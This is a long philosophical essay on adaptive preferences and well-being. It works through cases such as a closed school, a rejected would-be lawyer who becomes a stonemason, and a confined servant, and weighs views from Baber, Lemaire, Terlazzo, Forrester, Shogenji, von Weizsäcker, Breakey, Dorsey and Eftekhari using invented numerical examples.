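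To see why this is attractive, suppose the council is deciding whether to reopen the school, and the strength of Ana's desire for a degree is always ten times the probability of reopening. When reopening is 90 per cent likely, her desire has a strength of 9, and when it is 10 per cent likely, her desire has a strength of 1. On the simple account, the same degree would be worth nine times as much to her in the first case as in the second. On that account, the council could make the school hardly worth reopening just by telling people that it didn't intend to reopen it.

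A simple desire theorist can reply that the odds only cause Ana's desires, and that the desires themselves make the degree good for her. A taste for Handel has causes too, as Colburn pointed out, and is no worse for having them. The reply has some force, because a strict reading of Independence also seems to count against harmless changes. The hill walker came to prefer valleys because they were all she could manage, yet it seems wrong to disregard her love of them.

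It may help to ask whether a person would keep a preference if the odds of getting the alternative changed. If Ana wants a degree again as soon as the school reopens, her indifference depended on her chances of getting one. If she is still happy to stay away, the closure explains how her indifference began but no longer sustains it. Sociable Ana could respond in either way.

Dorsey's remedy relies on coherence, meaning how well a person's preferences fit with the rest of what she values. Suppose Ana admires educated people, urges her nieces to study and is still proud of her old essays. Her indifference to getting a degree herself then seems inconsistent with these values, and if we made her outlook coherent, she would probably want one again. We could then conclude, based on her own values, that the closure harmed her.

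But Ana could remove the inconsistency either by regaining her wish for a degree or by ceasing to care whether her nieces study. Which change is smaller depends on how much else in her outlook supports each attitude. If her values have changed thoroughly, so that she now thinks of studying as a lonely way to spend one's youth, her outlook may be as coherent as Tomas's. Coherence then gives no reason to send her back to school. Insisting that a coherent person would value learning brings in an objective standard without saying so.

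Independence doesn't mention any particular good, so it doesn't bring in an objective list. But it doesn't come from Ana's desires either. A Stoic who has trained himself to want whatever is going to happen would reject it, because he thinks what is good for him should depend on what is likely to happen. A desire theorist who adopts the principle has to overrule his view of his own good.

### What Ana could easily have wanted

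Baber doubts that people adapt as often as philosophers suppose, but she has also explained how a desire theorist could deal with those who do. She proposes that only satisfying preferences matters, and that a state of affairs is good for a person if it satisfies preferences she has or could easily have had. It is better if it is also fruitful, meaning that it leaves room for her to satisfy a range of further preferences of both kinds. On this view, the trouble with a deformed preference is that the person is satisfied with a fruitless situation, one in which she couldn't get much else if she wanted it.

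In this way, Baber reconstructs Sen's capability approach without an objective account of what is good. For example, she can distinguish fasting from starving because a fasting person could easily have wanted to eat and would then have been able to do so.

Her proposal leads to a different conclusion about sociable Ana. Suppose we count the desires Ana has at full strength. We then add the desires her situation would satisfy if she had the other set in the table, using an invented weight of one half.

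| | Her own desires | Desires she could easily have had | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| School open | 14 | ½ × 14 = 7 | 21 |
| School closed, Ana sociable | 14 | ½ × 4 = 2 | 16 |

If the school stays open, Ana gets the degree and the company she wants, and she would also be satisfied if she wanted only company. If it closes, she is satisfied only as long as she doesn't want a degree. The closure has harmed her by 5, even though she is as satisfied with her life as she would have been had the school stayed open.

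It is less clear why a preference that Ana doesn't have should affect how well her life is going. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* conflicts with Baber's view, since it holds that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. The simple account can already explain why an open school would be useful to Ana if she changed her mind next year, because it would count the desires she comes to have. Baber needs the stronger claim that the missing opportunity is bad for Ana even if she never changes her mind.

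The proposal also implies that harm is widespread. If Tomas could easily have wanted a degree, the closure harmed him too. So did the closure of any golf course where he could easily have come to enjoy playing. Baber could accept this and say that most such harms are tiny. To exclude golf because it matters less than learning, she would have to show that people's possible desires for golf are weaker or fewer.

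Deciding which preferences are nearby is harder. Ana wanted a degree until recently, so we can easily say that she could still have wanted one. The servant has been in the household since childhood, and a great deal would have had to be different for her to want to study law. The more thoroughly a person's circumstances have shaped her, the further away her other possible preferences seem, and the less harm we will find. Baber could hold the servant's abilities and temperament fixed and ask what she would have wanted in a wider range of circumstances. But Baber would then have to explain why the servant's temperament is more a part of who she is than her confinement since childhood.

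If Baber counts every preference Ana could easily have had, including the silly and unpleasant ones, she has not introduced an objective standard. But the standpoint from which Ana counts as worse off is not entirely her own, because it belongs partly to women she might have been.

### Leaving Ana's desires as they are

Subjectivism is the view that a thing contributes to your well-being to the extent that you have a favourable attitude towards it. Most subjectivists add that the attitude must be one you would have in ideal conditions, and adaptive preferences are one of their reasons for adding this. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Stéphane Lemaire (2020) argues that we shouldn't use conditions of autonomy, or any others, to erase adaptive attitudes or replace them with better ones. He thinks that idealising people's attitudes is a mistake and that adaptive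 preferences count against it.

Ana's case suggests why one might agree. If we disregarded sociable Ana's love of company because of how it arose, we would have to say that her friends do not benefit her and that losing them too would not harm her. If we replaced her desires with those of a student, we would be judging her life by what someone else wants. Colburn's view had the same problem with the servant's wish for a secure place in the household.

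Lemaire also argues that subjectivism without idealisation can explain why the well-being of people with adaptive attitudes shouldn't be limited to fulfilling those attitudes. The case of Resigned Ana shows one way this could be true. We judge each of her possible lives by the attitudes she would actually have in it, without correcting any of them, and compare the results. With the school closed, she has one modest desire and satisfies it, for a score of 4. With it open, she would have had two desires and satisfied both, for a score of 14. Her adaptive desire counts in full, but it doesn't limit how well her life could have gone.

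The same comparison gives 14 for sociable Ana in both lives. Someone who counts only her actual attitudes would find a harm only if her present life disappoints one of them. The title of Lemaire's *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2017) uses the word *actualist* for such a view. If Ana feels a pang when her niece graduates, or gets bored when the talk turns to the neighbours again, then the figures left something out, and the closure may have harmed her. If she has no such disappointments, an actualist should say that she is no worse off overall. This verdict comes entirely from her own standpoint, and many people will find it hard to accept.

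An actualist can make the conclusion that Ana wasn't harmed easier to accept by pointing out that the council may still have wronged her by closing the school. The closure certainly harmed any classmates who still wanted degrees. The council also couldn't have counted on Ana finding something else she loved as much. When the school closed, she was far more likely to end up frustrated or resigned to less, and the simple account counts both outcomes as harms.

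There may also be few people like sociable Ana. If most people who seem to have adapted still want what they lack, like the colostomy patients and, on Baber's reading, Jayamma, the simple account is wrong less often than the philosophical examples suggest. But this is little help in the case of a servant who has come to love her work in the household as much as she would have loved a life outside it.

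## If someone's desires change, which desires decide whether they were harmed?

Terlazzo discusses a would-be lawyer who becomes a stonemason. Suppose law schools rejected her because of her family's background, and she took the only other work she could get and came to love it. She now thinks law is a dreary way to spend one's life, though at eighteen she would have said that about cutting stone.

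Here are some invented scores for the two lives. Each row judges both lives by one set of desires.

| | Life as a lawyer | Life as a stonemason |
|---|---|---|
| By her desires before the change | 10 | 3 |
| By her desires after the change | 4 | 9 |

The law schools made her 7 points worse off measured by her earlier desires, but 5 points better off measured by her later ones. The comparative account has no rule for choosing which row to use.

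We could avoid choosing a row by judging each life by the desires the mason would have while leading it, as we did with Ana. If she would have kept her early desires had she become a lawyer, we would compare the 10 in the top row with the 9 in the bottom row, and the schools would have harmed her by 1. This diagonal comparison has defenders, but it needs a single scale of satisfaction, as did the comparison between Elster's villagers and industrial workers.

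### Trouble with either row

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, argues that if we always went by a person's earlier desires, almost every change of desire would be a mistake. People tend to bring about what they want, so someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to get it. Judged by her earlier desires, this is a reason against the change. But then we should never have given up our childhood desires, such as wanting to be astronauts.

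This needs some qualification, because many desires depend on our continuing to have them. If I want to have coffee tomorrow morning, that is usually because I expect to want it then. If I wake up wanting tea instead, giving me coffee doesn't benefit me. A child who wants to go into space probably doesn't want to go there as an adult who hates it. But some ambitions don't depend on our continuing to have them. At eighteen, the mason may have wanted to defend people like her parents in court, whether or not she would still care about them at forty. She might have thought that ceasing to care would be the worst part of failing.

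Judging harm by her later desires has the opposite problem. A law school could defend any exclusion by pointing out that the people it excluded are now happy elsewhere. Later desires also can't settle what she should want in the first place. If she could acquire either of two desires, each would favour the life in which she has it. Forrester suggests that only the ease of satisfying each desire is left to break the tie, so she should take up woodworking rather than long to go to Mars. But this test would favour desires for things she already has, since those are the easiest to satisfy.

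The servant entered the household as a child, so she has hardly any earlier desires to consider. The desires she would have had if she had grown up free are hypothetical, not part of her past.

### Terlazzo's two verdicts

Terlazzo thinks both points of view are partly right. She starts from what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. When someone forms an adaptive preference through such an experience, Terlazzo argues, what they now prefer may be better for them, as they now are, than what they used to want. But their earlier self might still have been better off going through a different transformation that didn't involve adapting to poor options. So it may have been bad for the would-be lawyer to become someone who wants to cut stone, although it is good for the mason to go on cutting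 it.

Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most plausible accounts of well-being. A hedonist, for example, can say that the mason enjoys her work and would be miserable in an office, but that she would have enjoyed life more if she had gone to law school at eighteen. A desire theorist can say that she now wants to cut stone, but that she could have become someone who wanted more and got it. An informed-desire theorist can add that she would still choose masonry today if she knew everything about both careers, but that she would have chosen law if she had known as much at eighteen.

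It is harder to get both verdicts from an objective-list account, since the goods on the list don't depend on what she wants, so her new preference can't by itself make masonry better for her. But much else has changed. She has a skill that took fifteen years to learn, and her friends are at the yard. If achievement and friendship are on the list, she would lose a good deal of both by starting again as a law student. She might still have had more of everything on the list if she had been a lawyer from the beginning. In this case, an objective-list theorist would reach the same verdicts even if she had secretly hated the stone all along, provided her skill and friendships were just as real.

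The two verdicts are compatible because one concerns the schools' decision to reject her at eighteen and the other a decision to make her a lawyer at forty. On the comparative account, we can hold that the schools harmed her and that sending her to law school now would also harm her. Someone who wants to help her can therefore condemn the schools without treating the life she has made as a mistake that somebody should correct.

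It is less useful if she asks the schools for compensation, because the court can't work out how much she has lost just from knowing that the change was bad from one point of view and that its result is good from another. She tells the court that she is glad the schools rejected her. If the court goes by her earlier desires, it will award her money for a loss that she doesn't think she has suffered. If it goes by her later ones, it will award her nothing, and the better excluded people adapt, the less the schools will owe them.

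We also don't yet know how to work out what was best for her earlier self. By the desires she had at eighteen, life as a lawyer was better by 7. If we judge each life by the desires she would have in it (the diagonal comparison), life as a lawyer was better by only 1. If she had come to love cutting stone at strength 11 instead of 9, the schools would have benefited her by 1 on the diagonal comparison, but she would still have lost 7 by her earlier desires. So even if we accept that there are two points of view, we still have to decide how to compare the lives.

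The court can at least award her something for the years between the rejection and when she began to like the work. She wanted to be a lawyer throughout those years and wasn't one, so on a desire account the schools made that part of her life worse, whether or not they made the rest worse.

### The desire machine

The mason didn't set out to change what she wanted. But as Raibley pointed out, on a desire account we could also improve our lives by deliberately wanting what we already have, which seems too easy. A woman who longs for a child could have one, or take a pill that removes the longing and makes her just as keen on her garden. If her satisfied desires were equally strong either way, the simple desire account implies that the two outcomes would be equally good for her.

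Forrester takes this to its limit by imagining a machine that performs minor surgery on your brain, after which you want everything that actually happens. You go back to the same world as before, but nothing frustrates you any more because you are in favour of all of it. You also have no reason to change anything, and you sink into what Forrester calls "a pitiable lethargy".

A desire theorist can easily explain why you shouldn't use Nozick's experience machine, since you want to write a great novel, not just to experience writing one. That explanation doesn't work for this machine, because the desires you have after the surgery really are satisfied. So a desire theorist seems to have to recommend using it, and a hedonist does too if you enjoy having everything you want. Forrester thinks both are wrong, because using this machine would clearly be bad for you.

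The machine resembles the character planning that the Stoics recommended and Elster accepted, so some people might disagree. But it hardly seems to be just a more thorough kind of Stoicism, because a character planner still prefers some things to others. After the surgery, you would want every murder that takes place and every illness your children catch.

You could appeal to your present desires, since you presumably don't want to become a person like that. This gives you a reason to stay out of the machine, but it doesn't explain why someone who has already been through it is badly off. It also doesn't apply to a person who was born wanting everything that happens.

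A more ambitious reply is that a rational change of desire should make your desires more coherent and build on the ones you already have. On this view, the surgery is too abrupt to count as an improvement of this kind. *The Desire Machine* raises several objections. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, yet it would be better for her to acquire some. Forrester's present desires aren't a coherent extension of those he had when he was five, but it wasn't irrational for him to grow up. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia cohered with his other desires.

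Dorsey tried to connect coherence more closely with experience by giving weight to what he called value data, people's judgements about a life they have lived. Forrester replies that anyone who had lived in the machine would judge that life excellent. Besides, each of us has lived only one life, so we each have only one such judgement.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey asks whether we have prudential reasons (reasons that come from our own good) to engineer our own preferences. A desire theorist who wants to deny that we do could compare desires to promises. If you promise to help me move house, you have a reason to help me. It doesn't follow that you have a reason to promise things you were going to do anyway, just to keep as many promises as possible. Similarly, your desire for a child may give you a reason to have one without giving you any reason to acquire desires that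 are easier to satisfy.

I find the comparison attractive as an account of what we have reason to do.

But it doesn't settle whether anyone has been harmed. Suppose your brother puts you through the machine while you are asleep. You made no decision, so there is no question about what you had reason to do, only about whether you are now worse off. On the simple desire account, you are better off than ever. Forrester makes the related complaint that a subjectivist can hardly explain what a person prudentially ought to do except by what would make her life go better.

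Forrester's own solution is to change the account of well-being. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and he thinks that a desire is fitting when its object is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more you gain when it is satisfied. If s is the strength of a satisfied desire and f is how fitting it is, from 0 to 1, then

well-being = the sum of f × s over all satisfied desires.

Suppose that in ordinary life you satisfy three desires of strength 10, each with a fittingness of 0.9. Your score is 27. After the surgery you satisfy 1,000 desires of strength 1, each with a fittingness of only 0.01, so your score falls to 10.

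These figures are invented, and changing them reveals a weakness. Someone who wants everything that happens has far more than 1,000 desires, and with 10,000 the machine would score higher, by 100 to 27. Forrester allows that unfitting desires may still count for something, but to avoid concluding that people are better off in the machine, he may have to say that most of these desires count for nothing, or that satisfying them makes a life worse.

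He acknowledges that his proposal is no longer purely subjectivist, because it judges desires by a standard that doesn't come from the person's actual desires. The standard can still vary between individuals, since it is fitting for his dog to want dog food but not for him to want it. But the proposal doesn't help much with the mason. Both law and stonework seem worth wanting, so we could give both careers full weight and still get a different answer from each row of the table.

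### Shogenji and the diagonal

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, tries to show that a person's values can be defective without appealing to any objective standard. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the world, so far as she is aware of it, matches what she values then. Values she had ten years ago don't count, because they may now mean as little to her as a stranger's values do.

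He writes W(x | y) for a person's well-being in condition x, judged by the values she has in condition y. If L is life as a lawyer and M is life as a mason, and if she would have kept her early values as a lawyer, the table becomes

W(L | L) = 10 and W(M | L) = 3, but W(L | M) = 4 and W(M | M) = 9.

Shogenji calls scores such as W(M | L) observed well-being, because the person is judging a life from outside it. He thinks we should instead use simulated well-being, which judges each life by the values she would have while living it. We would then compare W(L | L) with W(M | M), and the answer would no longer depend on which life she is living when she makes the comparison.

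Shogenji illustrates this with a choice between becoming a modestly successful musician and a life of idleness and indulgence. You now value both equally. If you become a musician, you will come to value that life more, partly because the people around you will share your interests. If you choose idleness, you will gradually get bored. You may still prefer idleness to being a musician, because by then you will hate the thought of practising. But you can imagine how satisfied you would have been if you had come to like practising, and Shogenji concludes that the musician's life is better for you.

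Shogenji says that you regret a choice if some other available life has a higher simulated score than the one you chose. On his view, your values are defective if you will regret getting what you value, and you should then try to change them, for example by spending time with different people or by trying an activity until it becomes familiar. So he thinks it can be right to change your desires, but only when the life you would then lead suits your new desires better than the alternatives would.

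For the servant, the result is the same as when we compared her scores in confinement and in freedom. But the proposal doesn't protect against the desire machine. After the surgery, the world matches your values perfectly, so it would be hard for any other life to get a higher simulated score. Shogenji could point out that a person too lethargic to look after her health won't stay satisfied for long. He also refuses to let intuitions about imaginary cases decide between theories of well-being, so he needn't be troubled by ours.

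We may also be unable to compare the 10 with the 9. Shogenji thinks that we often can't compare two lives that have few values in common. You might not regret being either a musician or a philosopher, but this needn't mean that the two lives are equally good. Similarly, you might be unable to choose between earning $110 and spending a day on the beach, even when the offer rises to $120. If the $110 and the day off had been exactly equal in value, you would have chosen the $120. Pettigrew has tried to construct a general scale for comparing such lives, but Shogenji doubts that this can be done without already comparing across different sets of values.

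If neither life is better, you can choose either without regret, and Shogenji sees nothing bad in that. It is more of a problem when somebody else chooses for you. The mason may have no regrets, but we can't say that the schools left her worse off, so the comparative account doesn't imply that they harmed her overall. Shogenji also simplifies by considering only one future time and ignoring the transition to it, which leaves out the mason's unhappy years. He admits he doesn't know how to weigh a period of serious suffering against a good later life when the person's values change in between.

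### Improvements that never go round in a circle

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale, since an economy helps to shape the preferences by which they judge it. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. His draft *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) argues that we can still use the rod if we know how its length changes.

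He uses "adaptive" in his own sense. A person's preferences are adaptive if they lean towards whatever she currently has. More exactly, for any two baskets of goods x and y,

if someone used to x prefers y to x, then someone used to y also prefers y to x,

and the same holds if we replace "prefers y to x" with "likes y at least as much as x". A person who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. The definition rules out a person who always thinks that the other city is better. It doesn't require her options to have been limited, and it says nothing against her preferences. Someone whose tastes never change counts as adaptive too.

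The definition also allows a person's preferences to conflict as the mason's do, since she prefers whichever life she is used to. Von Weizsäcker doesn't think economists should conclude that everyone ought to stay where they are. He asks whether a person could get from one basket to the other through an "improving sequence", a series of smaller changes, each of which she would welcome at the time. If she can get from x to y in this way but can't get back, then y is in a sense better.

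This would be useless if she could end up back where she started, and adaptive preferences alone don't prevent that. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets, which we can think of as three places to live.

| Where she is used to living | Her ranking, best first | Where she would be glad to move |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Town, village, city | Town |
| Town | City, town, village | City |
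| City | Village, city, town | Village |

Her preferences are adaptive, because she never regrets a move she has just made. But after three moves, each of which she welcomes, she is back where she started.

His first theorem shows that if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence is circular, provided that certain conditions hold. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a basket or in a person's tastes doesn't reverse a strict preference. She must never be satiated, so that she always prefers more of everything. Her tastes must also be regular. With two goods, this means that if we draw the indifference curves for two different sets of tastes through the same basket, they either coincide or meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, he also assumes, roughly, that if she can get from x to z by way of y, she can get there by way of some mixture of x and z. This version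 of the theorem assumes that her tastes in each period depend only on what she consumed in the period before.

The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case where we can put numbers on satisfaction. Assume that a basket is never worth more to anyone than to a person who is used to it. In Shogenji's notation, W(x | x) is at least as great as W(x | y). If she moves from x to y because she prefers it, then

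W(x | x) < W(y | x) ≤ W(y | y).

Her score on the diagonal therefore goes up with every move, and she can never return to a basket where it was lower.

In an invented example, the ways of life between the village and the city are numbered from 0 to 10, and a person used to life y gives life x a score of x − (x − y)²/5, where the second term is a penalty for strangeness. A villager gives her own life 0 and city life 10 − 20 = −10, while someone used to the city gives city life 10 and village life −20, so neither would move directly to the other's way of life. But the villager would move from 0 to 1, which she scores at 0.8. Once used to 1, she would move to 2, and after ten such steps she would be in the city. Someone used to the city would not take even one step back. By von Weizsäcker's standard, the city is therefore better, even though each of them prefers their own life to the other's.

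His second theorem is a converse to the first. Suppose that no improving sequence is circular, that preferences are continuous and never satiated, and that what a person ends up buying on a fixed budget doesn't depend on the tastes she began with. Then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) if and only if an improving sequence leads from x to y. V behaves much like the unchanging preferences that economists used to assume. In the example, the V of a way of life is its number.

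But V shows only where a person can get to by steps that she would welcome. Before she sets out, the villager would rather stay at home than end up in the city. To call the whole journey an improvement, von Weizsäcker needs his Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer an improving sequence to standing still, even though they know that their preferences will change on the way, as long as they don't expect to end up back where they started. He considers this a rather weak assumption, but it seems quite strong in the case of the villager, who might refuse the first step because she can see where the tenth will take her. If we went by her earlier desires, someone who coaxed her to the city would have made her worse off, even though she consented to every step.

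The theorems also don't show that people will find the best life open to them. Von Weizsäcker describes a consumer who has settled on one basket when a better one would cost no more. A series of improvements leads from one to the other, but she can't afford the early steps, so she stays where she is and thinks she has done as well as she can. A smoker may be in a similar position if he would be better off without cigarettes but lacks the willpower to get through the first few weeks. Von Weizsäcker suggests that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people in this position when they would otherwise have reached a better one.

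In both cases, the better life is still possible, but the servant's household has ruled hers out. Suppose it gives her a second blanket one winter, Sunday afternoons off the next year, and eventually a room of her own. She prefers each arrangement to the last and would never want to go back, so her life has followed an improving sequence. That would be true even if she had been locked in the house throughout.

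## Is there anything wrong with adaptation itself?

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had once been a slave, might have approved of the servant's adaptation. He taught that people who want things outside their control will inevitably be disappointed, and should stop wanting them. If nobody is going to unlock the door, a servant who no longer wishes to leave has one less reason to be unhappy. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all gave reasons to distrust preferences like hers. But if adapting is often the sensible thing to do in a bad situation, her having adapted may have little to do with what is wrong with her life.

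### The case for adapting

Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who agreed that happiness depends on wanting things one can get. A person adapts in this way when she loses a desire because she has little chance of fulfilling it or could do so only at great sacrifice. She must stop wanting the thing, not merely pursue something else, but she needn't retrain herself as methodically as a Stoic would. Elster approved of deliberate character planning and distrusted other kinds of adaptation. Breakey thinks this distinction is too sharp, since someone who burns her old photographs and makes herself leave the house is also shaping what she wants.

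His main argument is about happiness. Someone who pursues what she can't have will be disappointed, and in the meantime she will worry about things that other people control. The desire itself may be unpleasant, like an itch, and it competes with desires she could fulfil. These are reasons for her to lose the desire, even if what she wants is as good as she thinks.

Breakey also argues that adapting can give a person more control over her life. According to Epictetus, anyone who can give or take away what you want is your master, so you free yourself by wanting nothing that depends on others. This argument has some merit, since a household can't use the promise of a holiday to control a servant who doesn't care about holidays. But despite her indifference, the household still decides where she sleeps and whether she may see a doctor.

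Breakey argues that people who follow the Stoics' advice need not lead unambitious lives, because the Stoics didn't tell anyone to give up difficult projects. They found satisfaction in the effort, which bad luck can't take away. This helps a runner who trains hard and loses, but it helps less when others forbid someone to run.

Breakey thinks critics of adaptive preferences are often criticising something else. Here are five thoughts the servant might have about leaving, sorted by Breakey's categories.

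| Kind of change | What she thinks | Does she still want to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | "I want to leave, but it would be wicked" | Yes |
| Resignation | "I want to leave, but what I want doesn't count" | Yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting to leave only made me miserable, and I've stopped" | No |
| Sour grapes | "Nobody could be happy out there" | No, but only because of a belief for which she has no evidence |
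| Habitual scorn | "Whenever I think of the town, I think of the filth" | Yes, underneath the scorn |

Breakey reads Vasanti as resigned, so a reformer would not need to dismiss any of her preferences to dispute her belief that women must put up with abuse. Baber similarly concludes that such women never stopped preferring something better.

Breakey also suggests that the limits of adaptation may show what people need. If people without any control over their lives become helpless instead of adjusting their desires, that is some evidence that control is a need. But this test could easily miss other needs. The women near Mahabubnagar needed food even though they had felt no anger about their severe malnutrition.

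### Endorsing a preference on reflection

In 2009, Bruckner proposed a way to tell rational adaptive preferences from irrational ones. According to Breakey, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She needn't have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Since most people count their own happiness among their goals, Breakey expects they would usually endorse preferences that make them happier.

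Breakey makes an exception for people who have adapted to a mistaken view of their options. Epictetus described girls of fourteen who saw that men valued them only for pleasure and so put all their hopes in adorning themselves. In Breakey's reading, the girls adapted to what they took to be their only chance of happiness, without knowing about other chances or how soon this one would pass. If they had known, they might not have endorsed the preference.

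The plausibility of Bruckner's test depends on how much reflection it requires. If a moment's thought is enough, a person could endorse circular preferences, such as preferring a town to a village, a city to a town, and a village to a city. If she has to know everything relevant about every alternative, the test becomes an informed-desire account and has the same problems as other such accounts. Another problem arises if her reflection has to cover where the preference came from, because we then have to imagine someone who recognises that her preference is adaptive and keeps it anyway. Enoch thinks such a person is so unusual that we shouldn't put much confidence in our judgements about her.

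A preference that passes Bruckner's test may still have a harmful history. Resigned Ana, for example, could sensibly have endorsed her indifference to getting a degree, although the closure of her school had harmed her. The test can show that her preference gives her good reasons for acting now, but it doesn't measure how much the closure harmed her.

### Dorsey's two tests

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

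We can reconstruct his argument as two tests for any explanation of the problem. An explanation passes the contrast test if it shows why preferences shaped by limits are suspect when nobody objects to preferences shaped by, say, growing up in a particular town. It passes the relevance test if it depends on the limits and would not apply just as well to a preference that had nothing to do with them.

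The first explanation is that adaptive preferences are bad because they conflict with objective goods. Suppose a man with diabetes moves in with his daughter, who keeps no sweets in the house. He can't get to a shop, and after a few months he has lost his taste for them. His preference for other food is adaptive, and it is good for his health. His brother, who also has diabetes, can eat whatever he likes and has always liked sweets best. The brother's preference isn't adaptive, and it may shorten his life. If preferences are bad because they conflict with health, the brother has the bad one. The explanation may be right about both men, but it fails the relevance test because adaptation plays no part in it.

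Lack of autonomy seems a more promising explanation, since it concerns where a preference came from. Suppose a girl wants to play the trumpet, but the school band has only a trombone left. She takes it, and a year later she wouldn't swap it for a trumpet. Another girl takes up the trombone because everyone in her home town plays in a brass band. Neither girl chose the influence on her, and neither thought much about it. If that makes a preference less one's own, it does so in both cases, so the explanation fails the contrast test.

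If a theory of autonomy added a further condition, such as manipulation or injustice, its explanation would fail the relevance test. Parents could manipulate a child into loving the trombone, for example, even when every other instrument was available. Enoch could accept that failure, because on his criterion the injustice makes the difference.

In 2010, Dorsey diagnosed the problem as a bias towards the status quo. But people also tend to prefer the familiar when they have plenty of alternatives. A man who grew up on his mother's cooking may like it better than anything he could order in a restaurant, and nobody thinks his preference needs correcting. Limiting the diagnosis to preferences that change with what is available might exclude his, since he would keep his taste however many restaurants opened nearby. But someone who wants strawberries in June and apples in October has preferences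 that do change this way, and there is nothing wrong with those either.

On Khader's mixed view, a preference is adaptive only if it involves a shortfall in basic flourishing and has a bad origin. Suppose two women eat too little and are equally weak from hunger. One has never had enough food and has come to think her portion is normal. The other is rich and is following a fashion. Only the first woman's preference is adaptive, but it is hard to see how its origin makes her worse off than the second. If it doesn't, both women are badly off because they are hungry.

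The comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, because a shortfall and a bad origin may be worse together than the sum of the two. Someone who thinks so has to say what the poorer woman has lost that the richer one hasn't. Control over her life and fair treatment are plausible answers, but a person can lose either without adapting at all.

### Adaptation as evidence

Adaptation might be a clue that someone's life is going badly, even if it isn't what makes that life bad. Similarly, a doctor should take a fever seriously as a possible sign of pneumonia, even though many fevers are harmless and the fever isn't what makes pneumonia dangerous. The trombone and home cooking examples show that a preference can be adaptive without being bad, but they don't rule out that adaptive preferences are more likely than others to accompany a bad life.

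How strong this evidence is depends on the limits in question. An adaptive preference shows that someone's options were limited, but everyone's options are limited in some way. Hardly anything follows from learning that a girl's love of the trombone is adaptive. If we learn that a woman is content with one meal a day because she has never had two, the important fact is that she eats only one meal a day. Once we know how much she eats and how healthy she is, knowing that she has adapted adds little to the case that she is badly off, though it may help us predict whether she would want more if she could get it.

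Adaptation is more useful for explaining why reports of contentment are weak evidence of good treatment. Suppose that half of all households treat their servants well, and that 90 in 100 servants in those households tell visitors they are content. In the harsh households, only 30 in 100 would say so if nobody adapted. A visitor who knows these figures and meets a contented servant should think it 75 per cent likely that the household is a good one. If servants in harsh households adapt, so that 80 in 100 say they are content, that probability falls to about 53 per cent. This is barely higher than the 50 per cent the visitor started with, even though every servant may have told the truth.

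The calculation assumes that having contented servants is not what makes a household good. A hedonist who thinks the servants' contentment is real and lasting can't discount it as misleading evidence of their well-being, because it is part of their well-being. A desire theorist can trust a servant's report of what she wants now, but needs other evidence about what she would have wanted and got elsewhere. An objective-list theorist treats her contentment only as indirect evidence about things like her health or education.

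The servants' answers are weak evidence of the household's merits because the household helped to produce them. This problem doesn't depend on limited options either. A town council that paid for years of brass band lessons would face it too if it defended the lessons by pointing out how much everyone in town loves the trombone. For the same reason, Elster's farmer was wrong to justify his fence by the fox's low opinion of the grapes. He would have been just as wrong if he had changed the fox's mind by giving him all the apples he could eat.

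A person's preference may also be reliable evidence about one matter but not another. The chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive preferences that are unreliable about well-being from those that are unreliable about justice, and holds that only the former are irrational. A wheelchair user may know that her life is going well and still ask for less than she is owed, because she has never seen a bus she could board. We can believe what she says about her life without concluding that the buses are good enough.

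Breakey draws a similar line between a person's own life and other people's. The servant's preference can be a good reason to let her stay, but it is no reason to keep her daughter in the household. Since the door was locked, the servant was sensible to stop wanting to leave. But if she concludes that leaving would be bad for any woman, she has moved from Hellenistic adaptation to sour grapes.

### When reasons change their meaning

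Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences, though not all, involve a peculiar error in reasoning, in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind her preference. Suppose the would-be lawyer wanted to practise law because it was challenging, meaning that it involved difficult arguments. After the law schools reject her, she says that she prefers masonry because it is more challenging, now meaning that the stones are heavy. She has replaced her old standard with one that masonry was sure to meet, though she seems to be applying the old one to both careers.

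This differs from deciding to be a mason because she can't be a lawyer. Eftekhari allows that feasibility is one consideration in deciding what to do, and that some people may keep pursuing an infeasible option because giving up would betray their most cherished values. The mistake is to let an option's infeasibility change one's view of its qualities, or of how much those qualities matter.

Eftekhari gives the example of a driver whose long commute makes her care more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. Being unable to get the more efficient car gives her no reason to care less about efficiency, because her commute is as long as before. We can extend the example with a third car and some invented scores. Efficiency counts double at first, and the interior counts double after she adapts.

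| Car | Efficiency | Interior | Total before adapting | Total after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sold out) | 9 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 17 | 16 |

With A sold out, she should buy C, which scores 17 to B's 15 by her original weights. But she has persuaded herself that efficiency never mattered much, so she buys B and spends more on petrol for the next ten years. Changing her preferences to feel better about missing out on A has led her to choose the worse of the two remaining cars.

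This is a real error, and it would explain why some adaptive preferences are worse than others. Eftekhari's account does less well on Dorsey's relevance test, because the driver could have made the same mistake even if every car had still been for sale, perhaps because she wanted to agree with a friend who loved leather seats. She went wrong by changing her standard for a reason unrelated to her needs. Limits are one common cause of this, so Eftekhari explains how adaptation can go wrong, but not why limits should be worse than other causes.

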